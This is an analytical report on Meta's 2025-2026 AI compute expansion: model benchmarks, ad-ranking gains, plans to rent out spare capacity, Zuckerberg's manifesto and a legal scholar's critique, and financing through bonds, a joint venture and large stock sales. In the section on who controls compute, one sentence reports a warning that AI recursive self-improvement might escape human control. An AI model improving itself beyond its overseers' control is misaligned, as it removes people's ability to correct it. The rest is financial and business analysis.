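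Meta has done better on cost. Muse Ember, which Meta added by early November, scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task. Cheap models matter more to Meta than to most of its rivals because it offers its assistant free to a very large audience. Zuckerberg told analysts in July that simpler, more efficient models should answer the vast majority of questions (Meta).

It is hard to tell from these scores how much the extra compute helped. Between Llama 4 and Muse Wonder, Meta enlarged the cluster and replaced the lab's leadership, and the new team very probably changed the data and training methods too. To isolate the effect of compute, Meta would have to train the same model several times with different amounts of it, and it doesn't seem to have published such an experiment. Comparisons between companies have the same problem. The Amazon site that serves Anthropic has roughly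 twice the power of Prometheus, which may explain part of the 21-point gap, but differences in data and methods may also explain part of it.

Usage has grown quickly from a base that Meta hasn't published. The number of people using the Meta AI assistant each day rose 60% after Meta rebuilt it around Muse Spark. In August, Meta launched an agent called Muse, which carries out tasks on a person's behalf. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. That is fast for a new product, though some may have tried it once and left.

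Ten million people is also only about 0.3% of the 3.64 billion who use Meta's apps every day. If all of them used Muse as much as the first 10 million, Meta would need 364 times the compute that the agent uses now. *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, reports that Zuckerberg plans to make Muse ten times as efficient within a year and expects high profits from it within several years. Even with that efficiency gain, Meta would need about 36 times the compute that the agent uses now. A successful agent could therefore use a lot of capacity, but Meta doesn't yet know how many people want one.

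### Gains in advertising and the feeds

The results are much stronger in advertising, Meta's older business. Advertising revenue rose 27% in the second quarter of 2026, to $59.4 billion. Meta showed 14% more ads and charged 12% more for each, which together account for all of the growth. Only part of each increase comes from AI. Susan Li attributed the extra ads to more users, more time spent in the apps and changes in how many ads Meta shows, and the higher prices partly to a better economy and favourable exchange rates. Revenue rose 26% in the third quarter, with further increases in the number and price of ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026).

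Meta's figures for individual systems are more informative than total revenue. Li said that new models of users' interests, combined with the main ad-ranking model, had increased ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions by 15.7%. If both figures describe the same ads, conversions per click rose by about 7%, so Meta was also finding people who were more likely to buy.

The gains in the feeds are smaller. Meta's largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels, its short videos, raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. If each of Instagram's 2 billion daily users opened the app once a day, that would be 3 million extra visits a day. Many such gains add up, and time spent on Instagram grew by more than 10% over the year.

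Technology companies usually measure changes like these with a controlled experiment, giving the new system to a random group of users and comparing them with the rest, who keep the old one. If Meta did this, its figures reliably measure the effect of each new system, though Li gave no error margins or test lengths.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind can't separate the effect of compute from the effects of everything else in the new system. The Reels release combined faster inference with a new model design and a longer history of each user's activity. Suppose such a package raises conversions by 10%. The same design on the old amount of compute might have raised them by 6%, or it might have been too slow to use. In the second case, the gain can't be divided between the design and the compute, because it required both.

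Some of Meta's customer examples are weaker evidence. Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, used one of Meta's business agents to take bookings on WhatsApp. Over one month, its daily WhatsApp bookings were 44% higher than in the same period a year earlier. That comparison has no control group, and Movida may have grown or promoted WhatsApp more heavily in the meantime.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe Meta thinks it can make its ad systems more than ten times as complex. If compute also grew tenfold, the logarithmic relationship Meta found implies that accuracy would improve about 3.3 times as much as it does with one doubling. On this basis, ads could absorb much more compute, though with diminishing returns.

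### From a fallback to a business plan

In October 2025, Zuckerberg mentioned selling compute as one thing Meta could do if it built too much. But by May 2026, he was saying that Meta was considering a cloud business as a way to show investors that its AI spending could bring in revenue in ways other than improving its existing products (Quartz (2026)).

On 1 July, Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a business to sell its excess AI capacity. *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two forms the business might take. Meta could sell access to AI models running on its own machines, like Amazon's Bedrock service, or rent out the machines themselves, as CoreWeave does. Meta Compute had existed since January and has a much broader role, although Stanciuc calls it a new unit for this purpose.

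Meta's shares rose more than 10% during the day and closed about 9% higher, according to Deutscher's *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (2026). They had fallen nearly 15% since the start of the year. For a company worth around $1.5 trillion, a 9% rise adds well over $100 billion in market value, far more than Meta could soon earn from renting out a few buildings. Investors were probably reacting mainly to the idea that Meta could make money from its chips even if its own AI products failed.

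By contrast, shares of CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent capacity to Meta, fell 10.8% and 12.4% that day, as investors worried that Meta would buy less from them and compete with them for other customers (The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026)).

Zuckerberg confirmed on 9 July that Meta was exploring selling compute, which he said "makes sense" (Dina (2026), *Zuckerberg*). Eight days later, the New York Times reported that Anthropic was in early talks to lease capacity from Meta for $10 billion over two years, with an option to cancel early (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026)). Anthropic had reportedly suggested the idea in June. CNBC confirmed the talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute*.

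The deal would be small for Anthropic, which made $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months, according to a count in The Information. Neither company seems to have announced a contract by early December.

Meta has launched paid access to its models. Since July, developers have been able to build Muse Spark 1.1 into their own software through a paid API. Meta has also made its business agents available worldwide, and more than a million businesses use them every week. Both products earn money from Meta's compute without giving customers control of the chips. Zuckerberg prefers this arrangement because he expects "selling intelligence" to have a much higher margin than selling compute.

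### What Meta lacked

Meta already has much of what it needs to rent a whole building to one AI company. Such a customer has its own engineers and mainly wants working GPUs, a fast network and electricity. Meta would have to carefully separate the customer's systems from its own, since the most likely tenants are its competitors.

Meta also has an advantage over CoreWeave because it can rent out a large cluster for just a few months. A specialist cloud company can't easily do this, since it needs long contracts to satisfy its lenders. Meta has other businesses to support it and can use the cluster itself when the customer leaves. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues argue that SpaceX created the market for such short rentals in May, when it agreed to rent Anthropic capacity at its Colossus 1 data center for $1.25 billion a month. The contract runs for three years, but either side can end it with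 90 days' notice.

Running a general cloud service for thousands of companies is much harder. Customers expect guaranteed uptime, round-the-clock support, detailed billing, and security that their own auditors will accept. Meta's engineers have spent two decades building systems for colleagues, who can put up with rough tools and adapt to changes. Some of the new capacity is also poorly suited to a cloud service, such as the tents at Prometheus, which have no backup generators.

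Meta would need a different sales force too. It sells ads to millions of businesses, mostly through automated auctions, and the person who buys ads is rarely the one who chooses a cloud provider. Zuckerberg admitted in July that selling to cloud customers would be "somewhat of a new muscle". Amazon has had relationships with these customers for many years. Meta hired Dave Brown from AWS that month, and he knows the cloud business, but one executive can't supply those relationships.

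Ordinary cloud rental would also be less profitable than advertising. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put a basic provider's gross margin at about 30%, before sales, research and administrative costs. Meta's operating margin, which includes those costs, was 31% in the second quarter, even after $2.4 billion of legal charges. So the plan makes most sense if Meta can charge unusually high prices or sell something beyond access to the chips.

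### Insurance or a sign of overbuilding

Meta says it is short of compute, although Bloomberg's word "excess" suggests it has more than it can use. According to Meta's corrected transcript, Li told analysts in July that the company was "supply constrained" and would stay so for the foreseeable future. (She said "demand" on the call, but the rest of her answer makes sense only with "supply".) Executives have an obvious reason to say this while they are spending so much, so it helps to look at what Meta has done.

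Meta was still rapidly adding outside capacity, contracting for over 5 GW in the first half of 2026. The Information reports that it will spend $27 billion on data centers from Nebius, nine times the value of its late 2025 contract with the same company. These contracts are good evidence that Meta expects to need the compute, but they offer little evidence that it will, since a company that had overestimated future demand would sign them too.

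The amount of compute for sale is a better test of whether Meta has a surplus, and it looks small. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a deal on SpaceX's terms brings in about $50 billion a year per gigawatt, roughly three times the usual price. At that price, Anthropic's $5 billion a year would pay for about 100 megawatts, or about 300 at the usual price. Meta planned to have 7 GW by the end of 2026, so it would be renting out between 1% and 4% of that. A company with a large surplus would look for more than one tenant of this size.

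The price also explains why Meta might sell compute while it is short of it. Meta's third-quarter revenue was $64.6 billion, or $258 billion at an annual rate. That is $57 billion per gigawatt for the 4.5 GW it had in mid-2026, or $37 billion per gigawatt for the 7 GW planned for December. A customer paying SpaceX's price would therefore pay Meta about as much for a gigawatt of compute alone as Meta takes in per gigawatt from its whole business. An additional gigawatt used by Meta itself would almost certainly bring in far less than that average, at least at first.

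Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta was getting many offers "at a significant premium over what we paid". If those offers are close to SpaceX's price, Meta can rent capacity at the ordinary rate on long contracts and rent out some of its own for much more on short ones. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected Meta to do this selectively and to keep contracting for more capacity. They rejected the two conclusions the market drew on 1 July, that Meta had overbuilt and that CoreWeave and Nebius would lose Meta's business.

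High prices make renting out surplus compute a good business in 2026 but a less dependable form of insurance against a general fall in demand for AI. If demand fell, customers on 90-day terms would leave first, and the premium they pay would disappear with them. Even if the usual price of about $17 billion per gigawatt fell by half, a gigawatt would still rent for about $8.5 billion a year. Epoch AI's figure for servers and networking is $26 billion, or $4.7 billion a year over 5.5 years, which leaves $3.8 billion a year for electricity, buildings and staff. Meta could probably cover its costs at that price, provided it found tenants.

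Meta's claim of a shortage is therefore convincing for 2026 and probably for 2027. The evidence for later years is much weaker. Li herself said longer-term use was harder to predict, and the products that would need the most compute, such as the Muse agent, have barely started. If Meta has overbuilt, it will most likely find out in 2028 or later, when much of the capacity it has already signed for is due.

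### Who controls the compute

Zuckerberg set out his case for this building in a manifesto in the summer of 2026. He argued that companies should distribute superintelligence widely instead of centralizing it, and let each person decide what to use it for. On the July earnings call he said that society had always made progress this way. He also worries that citizens could lose their freedom if the state alone had very capable AI.

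The argument has strengths. A capable agent that costs little or nothing would give ordinary people help that only the rich can now afford, and Meta has more experience than almost any other company in getting a product to billions of users. It has also given some models away, including Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model released in August that can run on a personal computer. Anyone can download and modify it, and Meta can't switch off the downloaded copies.

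In *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (2026), the legal scholar Ellen Goodman objects that Zuckerberg ignores compute. She argues that control over it is as powerful a tool of domination as control over secret models. A personal agent can do only what the company running it allows. Open models don't remove the problem, because people still need scarce and expensive machines to build new ones or to serve them to many users. Zuckerberg made much the same point to investors in July, saying that having the compute to run open models would remain "a source of business advantage".

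Ownership of AI compute is already very concentrated. Goodman cites an Epoch AI estimate that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70% of the world's total. Meta isn't one of the four, so it could rightly argue that its building weakens them, but this may not spread ownership more widely. If the four owned 70 units out of 100 and Meta owned 10, doubling Meta's compute while everyone else's stayed the same would lower the four's share from 70% to 64% but raise the share of the five largest owners from 80% to 82%.

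These percentages overstate the owners' control in one respect, because the owners rent much of their compute to others. But the rental terms support Goodman. SpaceX can end Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 with 90 days' notice, even though Anthropic is one of the best-funded AI companies, and a small company or a university has less bargaining power. If Meta rents out capacity, customers gain another supplier, but so far it has discussed offering blocks that only a few companies could afford.

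Zuckerberg does recognise that compute will always be finite and that using it for one purpose takes it from another. His answer is to build more. He would use some of it for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, and commit "the significant majority" to people's individual goals. (Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI lab, warned in November that humanity might not be able to control such self-improvement if nothing constrained it.)

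Goodman replies that the companies would still decide the split, and that nobody could hold them to it. Most of Meta's new compute now goes to the lab, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, which gives her reason for doubt. Meta could keep the promise later, when more people use the finished models, but it has published no figures that would let outsiders check. It also isn't clear whether choosing ads for someone would count as serving that person's goals.

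Goodman would rather regulate compute as the United States has long regulated telephone networks and utilities. The owner of a large cluster might have to serve all customers on equal terms, or connect its systems to those of competitors. Such rules would stop Meta from refusing tenants because they make rival models. They would not create more compute, so someone would still have to decide who goes first in a shortage, and equal prices would favour whoever could pay the most. The rules might also discourage companies from building clusters if they could no longer reserve capacity for themselves.

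Her criticism of the manifesto is stronger than the case for any particular remedy. More construction can make AI cheaper and more widely available, as Zuckerberg hopes. But very few companies can build on this scale at about $38 billion per gigawatt, and each new campus gives its owner more compute to allocate.

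## Paying for the buildout, October 2025 to December 2026

In 2025 Meta could still pay for its data centers with the cash from its ads. Its operations generated $115.8 billion in cash and it spent $72.2 billion on capital expenditure, which left enough to buy back $26.3 billion of its shares. It stopped the buybacks after the third quarter. A year later it was selling new shares because it was spending more on buildings and chips than its operations brought in.

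### The budget for 2026

In January 2026, Meta forecast capital expenditure of $115–135 billion for the year. It raised the range to $125–145 billion in April, then raised only the lower end, to $130 billion in July and $135 billion in October. The midpoint rose from $125 billion to $140 billion, almost twice what Meta spent in 2025. Zuckerberg attributed most of April's increase to component prices, so the larger budget doesn't buy proportionally more capacity.

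| Quarter | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $36.2 billion | $22.1 billion | $14.1 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $32.2 billion | $19.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $31.9 billion | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (implied) | | $49.2–59.2 billion | |

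The third-quarter figures for spending and free cash flow come from EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026), and the earlier rows come from Meta's own results. Meta spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months, so it has to spend $49.2 billion to $59.2 billion in the fourth quarter to land within its full-year range. That is 41% to 69% more than it spent in the third quarter. The increase is plausible because Meta planned to add most of the year's capacity in the second half, and it confirmed the range three weeks into the fourth quarter. If chips arrive late, some of the spending will move into 2027.

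Meta has given no range for 2027, saying that it is still developing the budget and plans to keep investing heavily in both its established business and AI. At the implied fourth-quarter rate, it would spend $197–237 billion a year. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes Melissa Otto of S&P Global, who puts expected spending on technology infrastructure at $790 billion for 2026 and $1.2 trillion for 2027. If Meta's budget grew at the same rate, it would reach about $213 billion in 2027. Both estimates are consistent with the $194 billion a year that the $600 billion pledge would require if it covered four years and counted only capital expenditure.

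### Negative cash flow and the legal settlement

Meta had its first free cash flow shortfall in more than a decade in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026). As the table shows, this happened because capital expenditure rose by 76% between the first quarter and the third, while cash from operations stayed at about $32 billion a quarter.

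Meta's cash and marketable securities fell by $7.8 billion during the quarter, from $90.3 billion to $82.5 billion. Negative free cash flow accounts for $2.1 billion of that. Free cash flow excludes dividends and the taxes Meta pays when employees receive their shares. Those cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, and a similar amount in the third would explain the rest of the drop.

Free cash flow will probably be worse in the fourth quarter of 2026. Holiday advertising raised Meta's cash from operations by about 21% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. The same increase this year would bring it to about $40 billion for the quarter, leaving free cash flow between −$10 billion and −$20 billion.

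Profit also fell sharply in the third quarter, but mostly because of a legal settlement. In August, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general over the effect of its apps on teenagers' mental health, and it recorded a charge of $9.89 billion. The charge reduced operating income from $22.88 billion to $12.99 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s $74.5 Billion Fourth-Quarter Revenue Midpoint Exceeds Analysts’ Average* (2026). Operating income had been $20.54 billion a year earlier, so it fell by 37% but would have grown by 11% without the charge.

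Meta (2026) reported that its operating margin fell from 40% to 20%. Without the settlement charge, it would have been about 35%. The charge therefore accounts for about 15 points of the fall, and growth in Meta's other costs, including AI, accounts for about five.

The settlement barely affects the cash shortfall, because Meta will pay over many years. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) breaks down the total of up to $18.59 billion. About $12.7 billion is payable in annual installments over ten years, $5.3 billion depends on further conditions, and most of the remainder settles privacy claims. If Meta had paid a tenth of the $12.7 billion, all of the privacy claims and the states' legal costs before the end of September, those payments would have totaled about $1.8 billion. Free cash flow would still have been slightly negative without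 them.

A separate case could cost Meta much more cash. On 21 October a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on the company for violating the state's consumer law. Meta plans to appeal, but it may have to post a bond or other collateral in the meantime, and 15% interest adds $3.75 billion a year while the judgment stands. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the penalty would pay for about two thirds of a gigawatt.

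### The Blue Owl venture in Louisiana

To build its largest campus without owing most of the debt, Meta put the Louisiana site and the unfinished construction into a joint venture in October 2025. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, and each agreed to cover its share of the $27 billion construction cost.

Blue Owl committed $7 billion, according to *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock* (Deutscher, 2026). Meta had already paid for more than its share of the work, so the venture returned some of the money, which Meta recorded as a $2.55 billion distribution in the fourth quarter of 2025.

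Most of the financing is debt, borrowed by a company that holds Blue Owl's 80% stake rather than by Meta. The company sold about $27 billion of bonds that run until 2049, and the investment firm Pimco was the main buyer. That amount is more than 80% of the building cost, presumably because the company has to pay interest for several years before it receives any rent.

Meta will lease the entire campus from the venture when the buildings are ready. The leases initially run for four years, and Meta can extend them. Its rent will fund the interest and repayments on the bonds, so the bondholders depend on Meta even though it didn't issue the bonds.

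Four years of rent would not repay $27 billion, and few other companies could take over a campus of this size. So Meta also gave a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap.

Three accounting rules keep most of this off Meta's balance sheet:

- A company has to include a venture's debts in its own accounts only if it controls the venture. Meta concluded that it doesn't, so it records its 20% stake as an investment.
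- A lease becomes a liability only when it starts, and only for the years the tenant is reasonably certain to stay. At a rent of $3 billion a year, a four-year lease would add at most $12 billion to Meta's liabilities, while a 20-year lease could add up to $60 billion.
- Under a guarantee of this kind, the full payment becomes a liability only once Meta will probably have to make it.

The short lease gives Meta less freedom than it seems to. Meta would most want to leave if demand for AI collapsed, when the campus would be worth least and the guarantee would cost the most. Estimates of what Meta owes should probably include a large part of the $27 billion.

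Meta pays for the arrangement through its rent. The venture's bonds pay about 6.6% interest, while Meta paid 5.5% on 20-year bonds it sold in its own name the same month. On $27 billion, that difference is roughly $300 million a year. In return, Meta reports less debt and lower capital expenditure. Deutscher reports that Meta plans a similar partnership with the asset manager BlackRock for its El Paso campus.

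### Bond sales

Meta has also borrowed directly, raising $29.9 billion from bonds in the fourth quarter of 2025 and $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, after costs. Bondholders get fixed interest and their money back on a set date, but no votes or share of the profits.

| Date | Cash and marketable securities | Long-term debt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $77.8 billion | $28.8 billion | $49.0 billion |
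| End of 2025 | $81.6 billion | $58.7 billion | $22.8 billion |
| June 2026 | $90.3 billion | $83.7 billion | $6.6 billion |
| September 2026 | $82.5 billion | $80.9 billion | $1.5 billion |

In 21 months, Meta used up nearly all of a $49 billion cushion. The small fall in debt during the last quarter probably came from reclassifying bonds rather than repaying them early. Accountants move a bond out of long-term debt once it has less than a year to run, and Meta has $2.75 billion of bonds that mature in August 2027.

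By ordinary standards, the debt is still modest. Meta's operations generated more cash in 2025 than the company owed in September 2026, and interest at 5% would be about $4 billion a year, compared with operating income of $83 billion in 2025. Meta could borrow much more based on these figures, but they exclude the Louisiana venture and the long rental commitments, which lenders will also take into account.

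### Selling stock

Meta didn't rely on bonds alone because of how much money management expected to need. In May 2026, executives showed the board forecasts that the company would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as that autumn, according to *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026).

A rough calculation suggests that the forecast was realistic. If Meta spent $215 billion on capital expenditure in 2027 and its cash from operations grew by 20%, to about $165 billion, it would be $50 billion short. Dividends and taxes on employees' shares cost Meta about $24 billion in 2025, and similar payments would raise the shortfall to almost $75 billion. Over two or three years, shortfalls of that size would total $150–220 billion.

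A committee of Meta's independent directors also wanted to raise money "before competitors saturate various funding options" and named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. Alphabet had already sold $84.75 billion of stock in June. The committee said Meta had enough money for its current needs, so Meta's own sale was a precaution in case money became harder to raise later.

Meta launched the first two sales on 26 October 2026, with a planned total of $35 billion. It then increased the larger one by $2.5 billion, according to *Meta Upsizes Class A Stock Offering To $25 Bln* (2026). A third sale could follow in 2027.

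| Part of the plan | Amount | When Meta gets the cash | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | $25 billion | By 19 November 2027 | Priced at $625 a share |
| Convertible preferred shares | $12.5 billion | When the sale closes | Priced |
| Class C shares | Up to $60 billion | As Meta sells them | Not started |

The Class A shares are Meta's ordinary shares, with one vote each. Meta sold 40 million of them through a forward sale, which largely fixes the price now but lets Meta wait to take the money until it needs it. Affiliates of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs supply the shares to the underwriters and can borrow them from existing holders. Meta later issues 40 million new shares to the banks and receives about $24.9 billion, as EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) explains.

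The preferred shares come in $50 units and convert into common stock on 15 August 2029, so Meta never has to repay the buyers. Such shares usually pay a fixed dividend until they convert, which attracts investors who want income in the meantime. The underwriters also have options to buy more of both securities. Deutscher puts the common stock option at 3.375 billion shares, but the figure must be in dollars, because Meta has only about 2.5 billion shares.

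Meta plans to sell the Class C shares through an at-the-market program, which means selling them gradually on the exchange at the current price. It has not agreed on terms and doesn't expect to begin before the first quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More*, 2026). So Meta has sold $37.5 billion of stock but may not receive two thirds of the cash until late 2027.

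Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of the Class A shares. All three supply Meta, so some of their money would come back to them as orders. This circularity is a minor concern because $5 billion is less than 4% of Meta's 2026 budget, and other investors were willing to buy the rest. It would matter more if Meta came to depend on its suppliers for much of its funding.

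Dilution is also moderate. The 40 million Class A shares add 1.6% to the existing 2.54 billion. If Meta sells everything in the plan at about $630 per share, the new investors will own about 5.7% of the company, and someone who owned 1% before will own 0.94%. The company will also have $97.5 billion more cash, so the sale will make existing shareholders poorer only if Meta sells the shares too cheaply or invests the money badly.

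### Votes and the new share class

Class C exists to raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control. His Class B shares have ten votes each, so he holds about 60.6% of the votes but only about 13% of the company, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. He told the directors' committee that he would not support a large stock sale that reduced his voting power. The committee met 33 times over eight months before reaching an agreement with him.

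Under the agreement, Meta's new charter takes effect on 19 January 2027, and every shareholder then gets one non-voting Class C share for each share they hold. This works like a two-for-one split. A share worth $630 beforehand should become two shares trading at around $315 each, perhaps with a small discount on the non-voting one.

Zuckerberg's holding companies, with 56.1% of the votes, approved the change in writing on 20 October, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), so Meta did not hold a general vote. The independent directors could bargain with Zuckerberg, but the other shareholders could not have blocked the change.

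The planned sales alone would not have threatened Zuckerberg's voting majority. Meta's shares carry about 5.6 billion votes, so selling the full $97.5 billion as ordinary Class A stock would reduce his share of the votes from 60.6% to about 59%. Meta would have to issue about 1.2 billion Class A shares, worth roughly $750 billion at the October price, to push him below half. So he either expects Meta to raise far more than it has announced or cares about something besides keeping his majority.

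One likely reason is that Class C lets him sell shares too. Under Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), he can freely sell 20% of his Class C shares, or 10% of his total stake. Almazora notes that these sales would let him pay a one-time 5% tax on billionaires, which was on California's November ballot, without losing votes. In return, he agreed to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years.

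Zuckerberg generally has to give up a matching number of voting rights to sell the other 80%. But this condition lapses for 2.5% of his Class C shares every quarter, as long as he stays in a full-time leadership role. After eight years, he could sell all his Class C shares and keep his votes. He could then own about 6.5% of the company and have roughly as much control as he does now. Investors who buy Class C shares are therefore financing his plan for AI with no say in it, while his own exposure to the result could shrink over time.

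### How the cost reaches later years

Meta has so far deducted only a small part of its capital spending from its profits. Depreciation was $6.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 46% more than a year earlier, but capital expenditure that quarter was almost five times as large. Depreciation starts when equipment goes into use, so chips bought for an unfinished building don't yet reduce profit.

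How quickly the cost arrives depends on how long Meta assumes its servers will last. By Epoch AI's cost estimate, servers and networking make up 68% of the price of a data center, which would be about $96 billion of a $140 billion budget. Spread over four years, that costs $24 billion a year. Over six years it costs $16 billion. The assumption changes one year's purchases by $8 billion annually, and the differences add up if Meta buys the same amount every year:

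| Year of buying $96 billion of equipment | Annual charge, four-year life | Annual charge, 5.5-year life | Annual charge, six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24 billion | $17 billion | $16 billion |
| 2 | $48 billion | $35 billion | $32 billion |
| 3 | $72 billion | $52 billion | $48 billion |
| 4 | $96 billion | $70 billion | $64 billion |
| 5 | $96 billion | $87 billion | $80 billion |
| 6 | $96 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |

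By year 6 the assumed useful life no longer matters, because Meta replaces exactly what wears out and the annual depreciation charge equals its yearly spending. Before then, assuming a longer life raises reported profit considerably. The table also shows how much depreciation is still to come. For comparison, Meta's depreciation on everything it owned was $18.6 billion in 2025.

In November 2025, Michael Burry, who had predicted a fall in Meta's return on capital, made server life his main complaint about the large technology companies. He argued that AI chips become outdated in two to three years and that Meta's profits would be about 21% too high by 2028. The table shows a similar result for a less extreme assumption of four years. In year 3, depreciation over Meta's 5.5 years is $20 billion lower than it would be over four, a difference equal to about a quarter of the company's 2025 operating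 income.

But an outdated chip remains useful as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. The high rental prices of 2026 therefore support Meta's longer estimate of useful life. That estimate would look worse if power stayed scarce while chips became plentiful, because Meta would then want to use all its power for the newest chips.

### Investors' case for and against

Investors who back the spending can point to the advertising business. In the third quarter, revenue rose 26% and the price per ad rose 14%. Meta forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $73–76 billion, and the midpoint was above analysts' average estimate. Legal costs left net profit almost 50% below expectations, but the shares still rose by as much as 7% after the results, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

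Meta may also be able to reduce some of its running costs. Susan Li said that in offline tests the Muse models analysed posts and ads better than the older systems and cost over 80% less per item. Meta hasn't said whether it has made the same savings in live use. It is also moving money from Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, which lost $19.2 billion in 2025, but even closing the division would pay for only about half a gigawatt a year.

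A crude estimate puts Meta's annual return on its recent capital expenditure at about 9% before tax, well above the interest rate on its bonds. Meta spent $108 billion in the four quarters to September 2026. Excluding the settlement, its third-quarter operating income was $2.3 billion higher than a year earlier, or $9.4 billion at an annual rate. The true return could be higher, because much of the equipment isn't running yet, or lower, because revenue would have grown somewhat without the new data centers and most of their depreciation is still to come.

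The case against rests on how much Meta has already promised to spend. Almazora cites a Reuters figure of about $825 billion for Meta's future commitments. The quarterly filing lists $454.5 billion of non-cancelable commitments, and leases that haven't started probably make up most of the rest. The total is more than six times the cash Meta's operations are likely to generate in 2026. Li expects the AI businesses to begin adding revenue in 2027, but Meta hasn't said how much, and it doesn't report separate revenue or profit for Muse.

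Analysts at the investment bank William Blair expect investors "to continue to question the financing" and the chance of further capital raises. Otto says investors want to know how the spending will turn into shareholder returns. That concern seems justified, because advertising can support a budget of $140 billion with some borrowing, but $215 billion a year would need much faster advertising growth or a new source of income. Renting out spare compute could contribute, though Meta has not yet announced a large customer.

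### The autumn fall in AI shares

Meta priced its sale of Class A shares in the last week of October, days before the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about AI financing and returns. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

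Meta's shares held up much better. InsiderPost's *Olivan Javier filed a notice of share sale; launch of Muse Charm* (2026) reports that on 30 November its chief operating officer, Javier Olivan, planned to sell a small number at an average of $630.99. That is 1% above the October offering price and 6% below the $671.34 that Fortune (2026) gave in late April. Much of the difference is probably because chipmakers lose sales if their customers cut back on AI, whereas Meta would keep its advertising income and spend less.

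Meta's existing bonds have fixed rates, so the fall does not change the interest on them. Nervous lenders would demand higher rates on new bonds, but an extra percentage point on a $25 billion sale would cost $250 million a year, less than 0.2% of the 2026 budget. Meta is more exposed to higher rates through its landlords and cloud suppliers. Many of them have weaker credit than Meta and borrow heavily to build, and they would pass the added interest on to Meta in any new contract.

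The share price matters more for the Class C sale, which Meta has yet to begin. At $630 per existing share, selling $60 billion of new stock would add about 3.7% to the share count. If the price fell by a fifth first, the sale would add about 4.7%. Existing shareholders could tolerate that dilution. It would be a bigger problem if investors bought only half of the stock, because Meta would be short by $30 billion, the price of about 0.8 GW of capacity.
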